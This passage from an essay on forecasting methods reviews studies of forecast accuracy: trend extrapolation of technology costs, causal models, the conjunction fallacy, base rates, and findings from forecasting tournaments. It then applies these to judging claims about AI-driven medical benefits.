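chance of a lucky success = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × forecast length) ÷ 59

and then averaged this over lengths from 1 to 36 years. But no forecast in the study was shorter than ten years. Averaging from 10 to 36 raises the figure to 25%, and scenarios, at 31%, no longer beat it by a statistically significant margin.

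The same formula also changes Mullins's finding that accuracy did not depend on how far ahead people looked. Mullins reported that 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those longer than 20 years. But a ten-year forecast could miss by only 3 years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could miss by 9. A guess would succeed 12% of the time over ten years and 32% over thirty, so the longer forecasts improved on guessing by much less than the ten-year ones did.

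That agrees with an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate and that quantitative methods beat qualitative ones. Seven other attributes made no significant difference. They also suggested that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The 2018 results don't repeat this pattern, because only a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, the lowest share of the five main methods.

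### What happened to the causal forecasts?

The study's rule excluding "causal forecasts" can hardly have affected the results, though the term sounds like it covers the very forecasts that matter here. Appendix A defines them as statements of the form "Because of X, Y will happen", and describes them as few and "not verifiable". The analysts rejected only eight of the 769 forecasts as impossible to assess, and some of those were merely vague.

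The rule exists for a sensible reason. To score "because of X, Y will happen", a grader has to find out whether X happened, whether Y happened and whether X caused Y. The grader can often check the first two in a newspaper or a table of statistics, but the third may take a separate research project.

The way forecasts were extracted mattered more, because an analyst would record that a document predicted growth of 3.5% a year but not the reasoning behind it. A forecast with a careful pathway therefore looks the same in the data as one with no reasons. Mullins compared families of methods, and we can't tell from the results whether naming the steps behind a forecast made it more accurate.

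Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found a further problem. As he explained in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This led to some strange verdicts:

- A forecast from 1978 said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close. But the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, so the forecast failed.
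- A forecast from 1975 correctly described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. It failed because the stations had already had them in 1972.
- A forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no first date at all, but it still went into the comparison with random guessing.

He advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. That seems right for the comparison between trends and models, because the gap is small and a different scoring rule could reverse it.

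### A tested way to extend a trend

A cleaner test is possible for the cost of a technology, because a cost is a number and researchers can score every forecast in the same way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked with cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors, which became about 39% cheaper each year, to American milk, at about 2%. Their model is very simple:

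log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they extend that change from the latest figure:

forecast cost = cost today × e^(μτ)

Shocks don't cancel out in this model. After a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level, so the forecast becomes less certain the further it reaches. The variance of the error, measured in logarithms, is roughly

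K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and the second from error in the estimated trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by making 6,391 forecasts from many points in the past, each using only the latest six years of costs available at that point and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra number, estimated from the same forecasts.

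Their main example was the solar panel. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. For 2030, 17 years later, the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

With K = 0.15 and 33 past changes, the simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58. That implies about a 1% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Correcting for runs of good and bad years raises the chance to 5% and gives a 95% range of about 2 cents to $1.13 a watt. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, partly because of a glut. The price had fallen faster than the central forecast but was still well within the range.

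Extrapolating a cost trend requires no theory of why solar panels get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own causes, but found that long-term trends were consistent enough to forecast without modeling those causes. Experts with theories have sometimes done much worse. For several decades they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three, even though the record showed costs rising.

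There are two reasons for caution. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They used the complete records to decide this, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Even among the remaining technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead was slightly slower than the method predicted. Second, the method predicts only a technology's cost. A forecaster can use it to predict that solar panels or DNA sequencing will become cheap, but not who will benefit.

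### When a trend needs a causal account

An alternative to extending a trend is to model what drives it. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs fall because manufacturers learn from experience, so each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. Unlike a plain time trend, *Wright's law* includes a cause for the falling costs.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used past data to compare Wright's law, which predicts a technology's cost from cumulative production, with extrapolating the cost trend over time. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

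Wright's law and a time trend can give the same forecast because production often grows steadily. Suppose that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 10.6% a year, and both methods predict that it will keep doing so. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If production starts doubling every four years instead, Wright's law predicts a fall of 5.4% a year, while extending the old trend still gives 10.6%.

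The driver did change in the Second World War, when American military orders surged for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, cites a study he wrote with Diana Greenwald and Farmer that attributed the fall in production costs about equally to experience and to improvement that would have come with time anyway. The causal model therefore explained about half the fall, and it can help a government judge whether buying more of something will make it cheaper, which a trend alone can't do.

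A trend can end when the mechanism behind it reaches a limit. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 1,500 in 2000, a 45-fold gain. Another decade at that rate would have given about 68,000 megahertz in 2010, but the real figure was below 4,000. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which kept faster chips from overheating. Then the transistors became so small that they leaked current, and the voltage could not fall much further. Specialists foresaw this limit, which could not have been predicted from past speeds alone.

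One driver of life expectancy, the prevention of infant deaths, has an even firmer limit. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by only about two years over that decade. Much of the earlier gain had come from saving babies. Around 1915, about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday, so preventing all those deaths would have added roughly six years to the average life. Today fewer than 6 in 1,000 die, and saving them all would add less than half a year (0.006 × 79 = 0.47).

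The same question applies to the fall of about 2% a year in cancer death rates, which Amodei extended into the future. Part of that fall happened because people gave up smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and only about 11% do now, so there is much less room for smoking to fall further. For the trend to continue, screening and treatment will have to contribute more than they have so far. AI might help with both, but that is a claim about a mechanism, and the past trend isn't evidence for it.

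People who predict the end of a trend need a causal account just as much, and theirs can also be wrong. In the 1980s, many engineers expected the details on chips to stop shrinking at about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, because they thought light could not print anything finer. Manufacturers then printed finer details by using light of shorter wavelengths. The engineers had identified a real limit of one method but overlooked its replacements. Some limits hold for every method, such as the fact that infant deaths cannot fall below zero.

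Several trends in Farmer and Lafond's data broke, but the breaks were too small and infrequent to ruin the forecasts overall. This suggests that a forecaster should start from the trend and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as a driver that is measurably close to its limit and has no obvious substitute.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Forecasts about AI's benefits are seldom as easy to score as price forecasts. The usual problem is vague wording, and Open Philanthropy's review gives examples. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how often they had to be right to count as reliable. Even precise forecasts can be awkward to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available statistics started at age 15.

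Mullins gave each vague word a fixed meaning. "Significant" meant more than 15%, and "soon" meant within one to five years. This makes the scoring consistent, but the forecaster may have meant something else. Mullins also treated "likely" and "probably" as statements that the event would happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said "probably" and meant 65% would therefore be marked wrong 35% of the time and look less accurate than he was. Only 22% of the 435 forecasts needed no interpretation.

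Graders with different standards can reach very different totals. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with getting 86% of his predictions right, while a sceptical blogger who graded the same list put the figure at 7%. Leniency about dates can explain only part of this gap. Kurzweil's supporters can fairly object that a strict grader gives no credit for a prediction that came true a year or two late, but Diamandis put only 12 of the 147 predictions in that category. The rest of the gap depends on how loosely the graders interpreted the wording.

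A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock handled this in his forecasting contests by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. Old forecasts rarely came with such a list, so Mullins had to invent a benchmark.

Selection also makes the record harder to interpret. People tend to quote forecasts that now look brilliant or absurd, depending on whether they are arguing that long-term forecasting works. A systematic sample helps, but it is also selective. Muehlhauser chose Mullins's documents partly because their authors seemed careful and aware of how hard forecasting is, so the results may overstate the accuracy of long-term forecasts in general. The analysts also left 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts unverified,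 for lack of time or information. Forecasts of things that governments count every year, such as population, are easier to verify and may also be easier to get right.

Hindsight is the biggest problem when comparing forecasts with and without a mechanism. A reader who knows that craft shops did not revive can easily find the missing step in the forecast that electricity would save them, but might have called the same pathway complete if they had revived. Failed forecasts would then be classified as having no real mechanism, and mechanisms would seem to improve accuracy even if they made no difference.

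One safeguard is to have somebody classify the reasoning without knowing the outcome, though this is difficult with famous forecasts because their outcomes are well known. Another is to count only the gaps that people pointed out at the time, such as the early warning about missing studies behind Collins's timetable, and Hillestad and colleagues' point that hospitals might lose money on electronic records. These gaps are better evidence than any that a historian finds later. The surest method is to ask forecasters for their reasons and probabilities before anyone knows the answer.

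## Does explaining a forecast make it more accurate?

Asking forecasters for their reasons can change their forecasts. In many psychology experiments, people judged an event more likely after working out how it might happen, even though they had learned nothing new about it. The higher estimate may sometimes be justified, because an explanation can remind people of a possibility they had overlooked. Tournaments that score forecasts provide better evidence of which kinds of reasoning are associated with accuracy.

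### Why a cause makes an event seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

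These averages can't both be right, because an invasion with a suspension is only one of the ways in which a suspension could happen:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. Students made this error when estimating the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. On average, they gave a 2.2% chance to such a flood anywhere in North America and a 3.1% chance to one caused by an earthquake in California.

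Some of the difference may be reasonable. Separate groups answered the two questions, so people in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If the chance of an invasion is 1%, and the chance that an invasion would lead to a suspension is 40%, then the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%. The chance of a suspension for any reason must be at least as high. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low and the second group's was reasonable. The experiment shows that the estimates were inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong.

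Forgetting a possibility can't explain why people also make the error when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% of the students chose it. When the second statement instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, 29% made the error, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to account for about half of the mistakes.

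Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. In the Polish example, the effect has a 40% chance once the cause has happened, and this raises the estimate for the combination. People make this mistake less often when they think in whole numbers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about a quarter did.

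A causal pathway is a combination of events, so a benefit can't be more likely to arrive by the named steps than to arrive at all. For example, regulators might approve rentosertib by September 2030 even if the drug helps patients in some way other than by blocking TNIK. Adding a step to a prediction makes it easier to imagine but no more likely to come true in full. Good evidence for a step, however, can justify a higher probability.

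### Explaining one outcome or several

People also become more confident when they come up with the explanation themselves. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely than others did. In a later experiment on social theories, the effect lasted at least a week.

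Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a reason. To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. They then look for information that supports it, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and neglect other possibilities. Someone who explains how AI will cure Alzheimer's disease within ten years might therefore treat an ambiguous trial result as promising, while a sceptic who explains why no cure will come could treat it as another failure.

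One remedy is to explain a second outcome. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that this reduced the bias even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. People who had explained two outcomes also considered others without being asked. But the effect depended on how plausible the second outcome seemed, so a forecaster would probably gain little from writing a weak case for an alternative.

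Greater confidence can improve a forecast. Someone who gives a 30% chance to events that happen half the time would get a better Brier score by being more confident that they will happen. The experiments give a reason to distrust the confidence that comes from an explanation, but researchers need real forecasts with known outcomes to measure the effect on accuracy.

### The inside view and the outside view

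A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as who is involved and what they are likely to do next. A forecaster taking the outside view finds a group of similar cases, called a comparison class or reference class, and checks how often the event happened in them.

Kahneman learned the difference in the 1970s, while helping to write a curriculum on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members of his team estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

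*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues) gives an example from a 2019 tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un "goes to great lengths" to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017. The second forecaster's reasoning pointed to the right answer, but North Korea launched a medium-range missile on 2 October, two days after the period ended.

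Forecasters usually name mechanisms when they take the inside view, but they can also use them in the outside view. For example, Minikel and colleagues counted how often drugs succeeded when human genetics supported their targets. Their comparison class was drug programmes with the same kind of evidence for a mechanism.

### What accurate forecasters wrote

Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse forecasters' explanations from two sets of tournaments, both funded by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The first dataset had 27,507 explanations from 485 people whom the agency recruited online for the 2019 tournament. The second had 69,263 explanations from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed between 2011 and 2015.

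People who used comparison classes more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who weighed opposing arguments more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These relationships are modest. Squaring the correlations shows that the use of comparison classes accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and 10% in the Good Judgment Project.

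Giving more reasons for the same conclusion had a weaker correlation with accuracy in 2019 (0.11), about the same as writing more words (0.12). This suggests that a longer argument for one side is a poor sign of accuracy. Forecasters who add supporting reasons with words like "moreover" may only be getting more confident, whereas a "however" may mean they have noticed a real problem.

These correlations don't show that comparison classes caused the better forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's data included superforecasters, whom the organisers had selected for their accuracy in earlier years, and talented people may forecast well and also happen to like base rates. Training and teamwork, which the organisers assigned at random, increased both accuracy and the use of comparison classes. That supports a causal link but doesn't prove one, because people also learned other things from their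 training and teammates.

Karvetski and colleagues also did not measure whether a forecaster named a mechanism. Their software looked for signs of a comparison class, such as the words "average", "last" and "year", so it could give the same score to someone who used only a base rate and someone who combined a base rate with a careful causal pathway. People who weighed opposing arguments may have been comparing two mechanisms.

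The questions also differed greatly from forecasts about transformative AI. They ran for several weeks to about a year or slightly more, with an average of 97 days in 2019. In that time most governments stay in power and most wars continue, so the recent past is a good guide. Only 15 of the 399 questions in 2019 concerned technology, and these included a possible nuclear accident and a telecommunications merger. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead has fewer comparable cases and more reason to expect conditions to change.

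*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) came somewhat closer to comparing causal reasoning with base rates. In the project's fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used. Using comparison classes was associated with better accuracy. Reasoning about powerful people and their preferences made no detectable difference, and neither did reasoning about the rules of institutions. Forecasters reported thinking about powerful people 1,506 times and using comparison classes only 580 times.

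Many explanations in politics are about what leaders want and what institutions allow, so this result counts against simple causal stories. But the forecasters classified their own reasoning, and self-reports are unreliable. When Karvetski and colleagues compared the boxes forecasters ticked with their software's scores, the correlation was only 0.29. A forecaster who wrote about a leader's wishes may also have lacked good evidence of them.

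Knowledge of the subject still seems to help. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) found that political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy among 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Knowledge can improve a forecast by helping the forecaster understand causes, but it can also help them choose a better comparison class.

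### Training people to think in scenarios

The Good Judgment Project also tested training by randomly assigning forecasters to groups. In the first year, one group received no training, one learned to think in scenarios and one learned to reason about probabilities. Each course took about 45 minutes.

Scenario training taught people to imagine several possible futures, question their assumptions and identify "the key causal drivers". Probability training taught them to use comparison classes, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. The table gives average scores from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) for forecasts made in the first week of a question. The scores use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would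 score 0.5.

| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but able to see other people's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training did better than those with none, and people with probability training did better still. Chang and colleagues reanalysed the first year using only people who had answered more than 30 questions. In that group, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no reliable difference between them.

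This is some of the best evidence for causal thinking, because people were randomly assigned to the courses. But identifying causes was only one part of scenario training. The course also warned people not to predict too much change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It taught them to consider several futures, which is close to the remedy that Hirt and Markman tested. Any of these lessons could have produced the improvement.

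### Can social scientists predict social change?

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether researchers who study a subject can use its theories to forecast what happens next. During the first year of the COVID pandemic, the organisers asked teams to predict up to 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They gave every team the past data, and chose subjects for which there were theories about how a pandemic might affect people.

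In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast six months with more recent data. The organisers scored them with a scaled error:

scaled error = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average monthly change in the past data

A score of 1 means the forecast was as accurate as predicting "the same as last month" had been before the tournament, and higher scores are worse.

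On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods or a sample of 802 members of the public. In the second tournament, extending a straight line through the past data predicted political polarisation with about half the scientists' error. The scientists did better on some other subjects, especially bias about gender and careers.

In both tournaments, teams that used past data were more accurate overall than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and forecasts made without data were not significantly better on any of the 12 measures. Teams that used simpler statistical models also did better than those that used complex ones. Considering the likely course of the pandemic did not significantly improve a team's accuracy.

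The Forecasting Collaborative put theory and intuition in the same category, so a researcher with a well-tested theory of how fear of disease affects prejudice counted the same as one with a hunch. The most useful comparison would be between data alone and data combined with theory. Only 26 forecasts in the first tournament and 32 in the second combined the two, which is too few to show whether a good theory improves a forecast based on a trend.

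There was also some evidence that expertise helped. Teams whose members had published research on the subject were more accurate, although this explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

The timing of the tournaments made the task unusually hard, because many measures changed abruptly in the first six months of the pandemic and then began to return to their earlier levels. Teams that took part twice got more help from new data than from their existing theories. Their average error for November 2020 to April 2021 was 2.54 in their first forecasts and 1.99 after they had seen data from the early pandemic.

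The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that many theories describe individuals or small groups and may not apply to a whole society. The early electrical engineers had a similar problem moving from one workshop to manufacturing as a whole.

### Breaking a question into parts

Causal knowledge can also help people decide how to divide a difficult question. Suppose that someone wants to know how many pairs of glasses people buy in a country each year. Instead of guessing the total, the person can estimate

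pairs sold = population × share who wear glasses × pairs bought per wearer per year

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected breaking up a question to help mainly when the answer was a very large number that people were very uncertain about. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that it improved accuracy for nine problems of this kind, but not for six others. Their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, confirmed the pattern. For more familiar quantities, breaking up the question often made the estimates worse.

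Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each of three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the errors are independent. They partly cancel, so the typical error in the answer is

1.5^√3 ≈ 2

or a factor of about two. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten. But if people can already guess the total to within 30%, splitting it into three poorly known parts will make their answer less accurate. If the errors all lean in the same direction, they won't cancel, and the result will be worse still.

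These problems involved estimates of quantities, which are easier to check than forecasts of social change. The method also works only if the parts determine the answer. A forecaster who estimates a drug's benefits from the number of patients and the size of its effect will overestimate them if many patients can't afford the drug.

### Adding causes to a trend

Forecasters can use simple causal knowledge without building a full model. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, asked which way the known causes were pushing each series of data, and sorted them into five types:

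- **Growth** pushes the series up, whatever it has done recently.
- **Decay** pushes it down.
- **Supporting** forces reinforce the recent trend.
- **Opposing** forces work against the recent trend.
- **Regressing** forces pull the series towards a typical value.

They used these labels to decide how much weight to give each of several extrapolations. If a series had recently risen but its main causes were pushing it down, for example, a forecaster could give the rise less weight. The method made forecasts more accurate across 104 annual series of economic and population data. It helped most when the causes were clear and the researchers expected their effects to be strong, as in forecasts further into the future.

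Sometimes two causes push in opposite directions. The number of people who die on the roads depends on how much people drive and how dangerous each mile is:

road deaths = miles driven × deaths per mile

If driving grows by 3% a year and deaths per mile fall by 4%, total deaths fall by about 1% a year (1.03 × 0.96 = 0.99). If growth in driving then slows to 1%, total deaths will fall by about 3% a year. Someone who forecast deaths by extending only the trend in the total would miss this change. Similarly, a growing and ageing population raises total cancer deaths, while a falling risk at each age lowers them.

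In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested this approach with 800 forecasts of 12 series, one to ten years ahead. They expected it to work if each part had consistent causes and was reasonably easy to forecast. The typical error fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met these conditions, but the method made little difference for the other three.

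A related method combines such causal judgements with other rules for choosing extrapolations. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy reported in *Rule-Based Forecasting* that, under ideal conditions, its errors were a third smaller than those from giving every extrapolation equal weight. These conditions included good knowledge of the subject, a strong trend and a long forecasting period. Without them, the method had no effect on accuracy.

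These results are encouraging for long-term forecasts, but Armstrong had helped develop the methods he was testing, so independent tests would be more convincing. The results also support only a limited use of causal knowledge. The researchers started from measured trends and used causal knowledge to adjust their forecasts. They mostly needed to know the direction of each force, whereas a forecast that AI will cure a disease depends on a series of specific events.

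### Start with a base rate, then adjust it

A forecaster can combine the two views by first finding a base rate and then asking how the case differs. The order matters because someone who has already imagined a detailed success may give too little weight to the record of failures.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

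new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the event will happen ÷ chance of seeing it if the event won't happen)

The earlier figures for drugs provide an example, with a base rate of 10% and success 2.6 times as likely with genetic support. About 16% of the successful programmes then have genetic support, compared with 6% of the failures. For a programme with such support,

new odds = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.16 ÷ 0.06) ≈ 0.30

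which again gives a probability of about 23%.

Most causal arguments don't come with such measurements. To lower the forecast for rentosertib's approval from the 52% base rate to 40%, for example, a forecaster has to believe that evidence as weak as rentosertib's is about 1.6 times as common among drugs that fail as among drugs that succeed. If the forecaster writes down that ratio, other people can at least dispute it.

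Choosing a comparison class is often harder than adjusting its base rate. For a new osteoporosis drug in phase III, the 84% success rate for osteoporosis drugs is a better starting point than the 58% average for all diseases, but to understand why, a forecaster needs to know that tests on rats are unusually reliable for osteoporosis. Causal knowledge can therefore improve the outside view by showing which past cases are similar.

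The choice is hardest for the most ambitious predictions. If AI changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, there would be very few comparable cases, too few for an informative average. A forecaster can still find useful base rates for smaller parts of the prediction, such as how long hospitals take to adopt new equipment or how often drugs fail in phase II trials.

Base rates also sometimes lead good forecasters to the wrong answer. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed without a death. This was sensible, because at a constant rate the chance of a death in the last 20 days would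 be only about 4%. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although training and teamwork both improved accuracy across the tournament.

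## How should a claim about AI benefits be judged?

A single outcome is a poor test of how well someone reasoned, because a careful forecast can turn out wrong and a careless one right. Patients, investors and governments also have to decide how far to rely on a claim before anyone knows the outcome. Past forecasts suggest eight things they can look for.

| Criterion | A finding that supports it |
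|---|---|
| A measurable result with a date | Two people graded the same predictions by Kurzweil and credited him with 86% and 7% |
| Named steps, without filler terms | "Accelerate" could refer to any stage of drug development, but for rentosertib AI shortened only a stage of about 18 months out of nearly eleven years |
| Evidence for each step | Drugs with genetic evidence for their target were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market |
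| The bottleneck identified and addressed | Electric motors saved coal, which was at most 3% of a product's cost |
| Someone able and willing to adopt the result | Hospitals had to pay for electronic records, but insurers stood to keep the savings |
| A base rate or trend as the starting point | Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate |
| Rival pathways counted | A treatment for sickle cell disease came through CRISPR gene editing, which nobody could have named in 1999 |
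| An early observation that would show the claim failing | Defenders of RAND's $81 billion forecast could blame any missing savings on doctors who used the records badly |

The evidence for these criteria is uneven. The finding about genetic evidence comes from thousands of drug programmes, but no study has separately tested whether naming the steps makes a forecast more accurate. Named steps are still worth asking for because other people can check them.

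Some claims don't need to meet all eight criteria. Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel prices could leave out the steps because it extended a long series of measurements. The criteria about steps, bottlenecks and adopters apply to predictions of a break from the past record. Most predictions that AI will transform medicine are of this kind.

### A result that two people would score the same way

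BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* (2023) contains two versions of one industry forecast. In the version at the top, over half of the drugs the FDA approves in 2030 will involve AI in their discovery and development. In the article itself, over half of approved drugs will involve AI "in their development and/or manufacturing" within ten years (by 2033). A drug whose maker used AI just to run the factory would count only in the second version.

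The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked a more exact question in *Wave 2* (2025). It asked 277 experts on AI, economics and policy to estimate what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. Their central forecasts, made in August and September 2025, were 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040.

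Even here, the term "AI-discovered" was unclear. Some forecasters took it to include early uses of machine learning, while others asked whether ordinary statistical methods would count. One argued that 2027 was too soon because no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started a phase III trial. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib was already in phase III, so this argument works only if zasocitinib doesn't count as AI-discovered. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreement on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count.

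### What each step is worth

Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation can make it "1,000 times more efficient". "Efficient" is vague here, despite the exact-sounding number. It could mean that discovery becomes cheaper or faster, or that fewer candidates fail, and these would have very different effects on when a patient gets a drug.

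The evidence for a step should also come from conditions like those in which people will carry it out. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months with AI and automated testing, compared with the usual 6 to 12. The researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation might reduce it to one or two weeks. Only the six-month figure was observed, and it included shipping delays. Anyone who bases a forecast on the one-to-two-week estimate is assuming that those delays won't occur.

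Suppose that a pathway has five steps and that each has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

Each 80% must be the chance that its step succeeds *if the earlier ones have succeeded*, because successes tend to go together. A drug that works strikingly well in phase II is more likely than most to pass phase III, and doctors are more likely to want to prescribe it. Someone who judges each step in isolation and then multiplies will often get an overall probability that is too low.

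People can make up the steps they are asked for, so detail alone has no value as evidence. A chatbot can write a ten-step route to any cure within seconds, and readers may find the longer story more convincing because of the conjunction fallacy. A step should therefore be judged only by the evidence for it, and a step without evidence should count as a gap, however well someone describes it. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also gives some protection, since each extra step lowers the overall chance. If a forecaster adds three more steps at 90% each, the chance falls from 33% to 24%.

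Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If someone splits each of the five steps in two and still gives every piece 80%, the total falls to 11%, even though the claim is the same. Each half should get about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. When a forecaster multiplies many steps to reach a tiny probability, it is worth checking whether some of them are really the same step.

### The slow step and the people who must act

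Forecasts about the tuberculosis vaccine M72 are a good model for claims about AI, though they don't involve AI. Metaculus' *Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026) reports the views of 15 professional forecasters, who treated approval and use as separate questions. Their median date for a licence was February 2032, with a 28% chance that the vaccine would not be licensed before the end of 2039. Their median estimate of the number of people vaccinated before 2040 was 168 million, with a 34% chance of fewer than 200,000.

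The forecasters expected supply to be the main problem after approval. The tuberculosis vaccine M72 contains an ingredient from the drug company GSK, which also uses it in a shingles vaccine that earns $4 billion a year. GSK has declined to spend about $200 million on producing more of the ingredient for M72, which would earn far less.

Almost nobody will get M72 if it has no licence, so the lack of a licence accounts for 28 of the 34 percentage points in the probability that hardly anyone gets it in time. The other 6 points are the probability that regulators approve the vaccine but it still reaches hardly anyone in time. A forecast of approval alone would leave out that possibility and the larger one that supplies stay short for years.

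The same forecasters considered gene-drive mosquitoes essentially ready. These insects carry an engineered trait that spreads through a wild population to shrink it or stop it from transmitting malaria. The forecasters still didn't expect the first release until 2036, because an official who approves it risks their career and gains little if it works. More intelligence in the laboratory wouldn't change that official's incentives.

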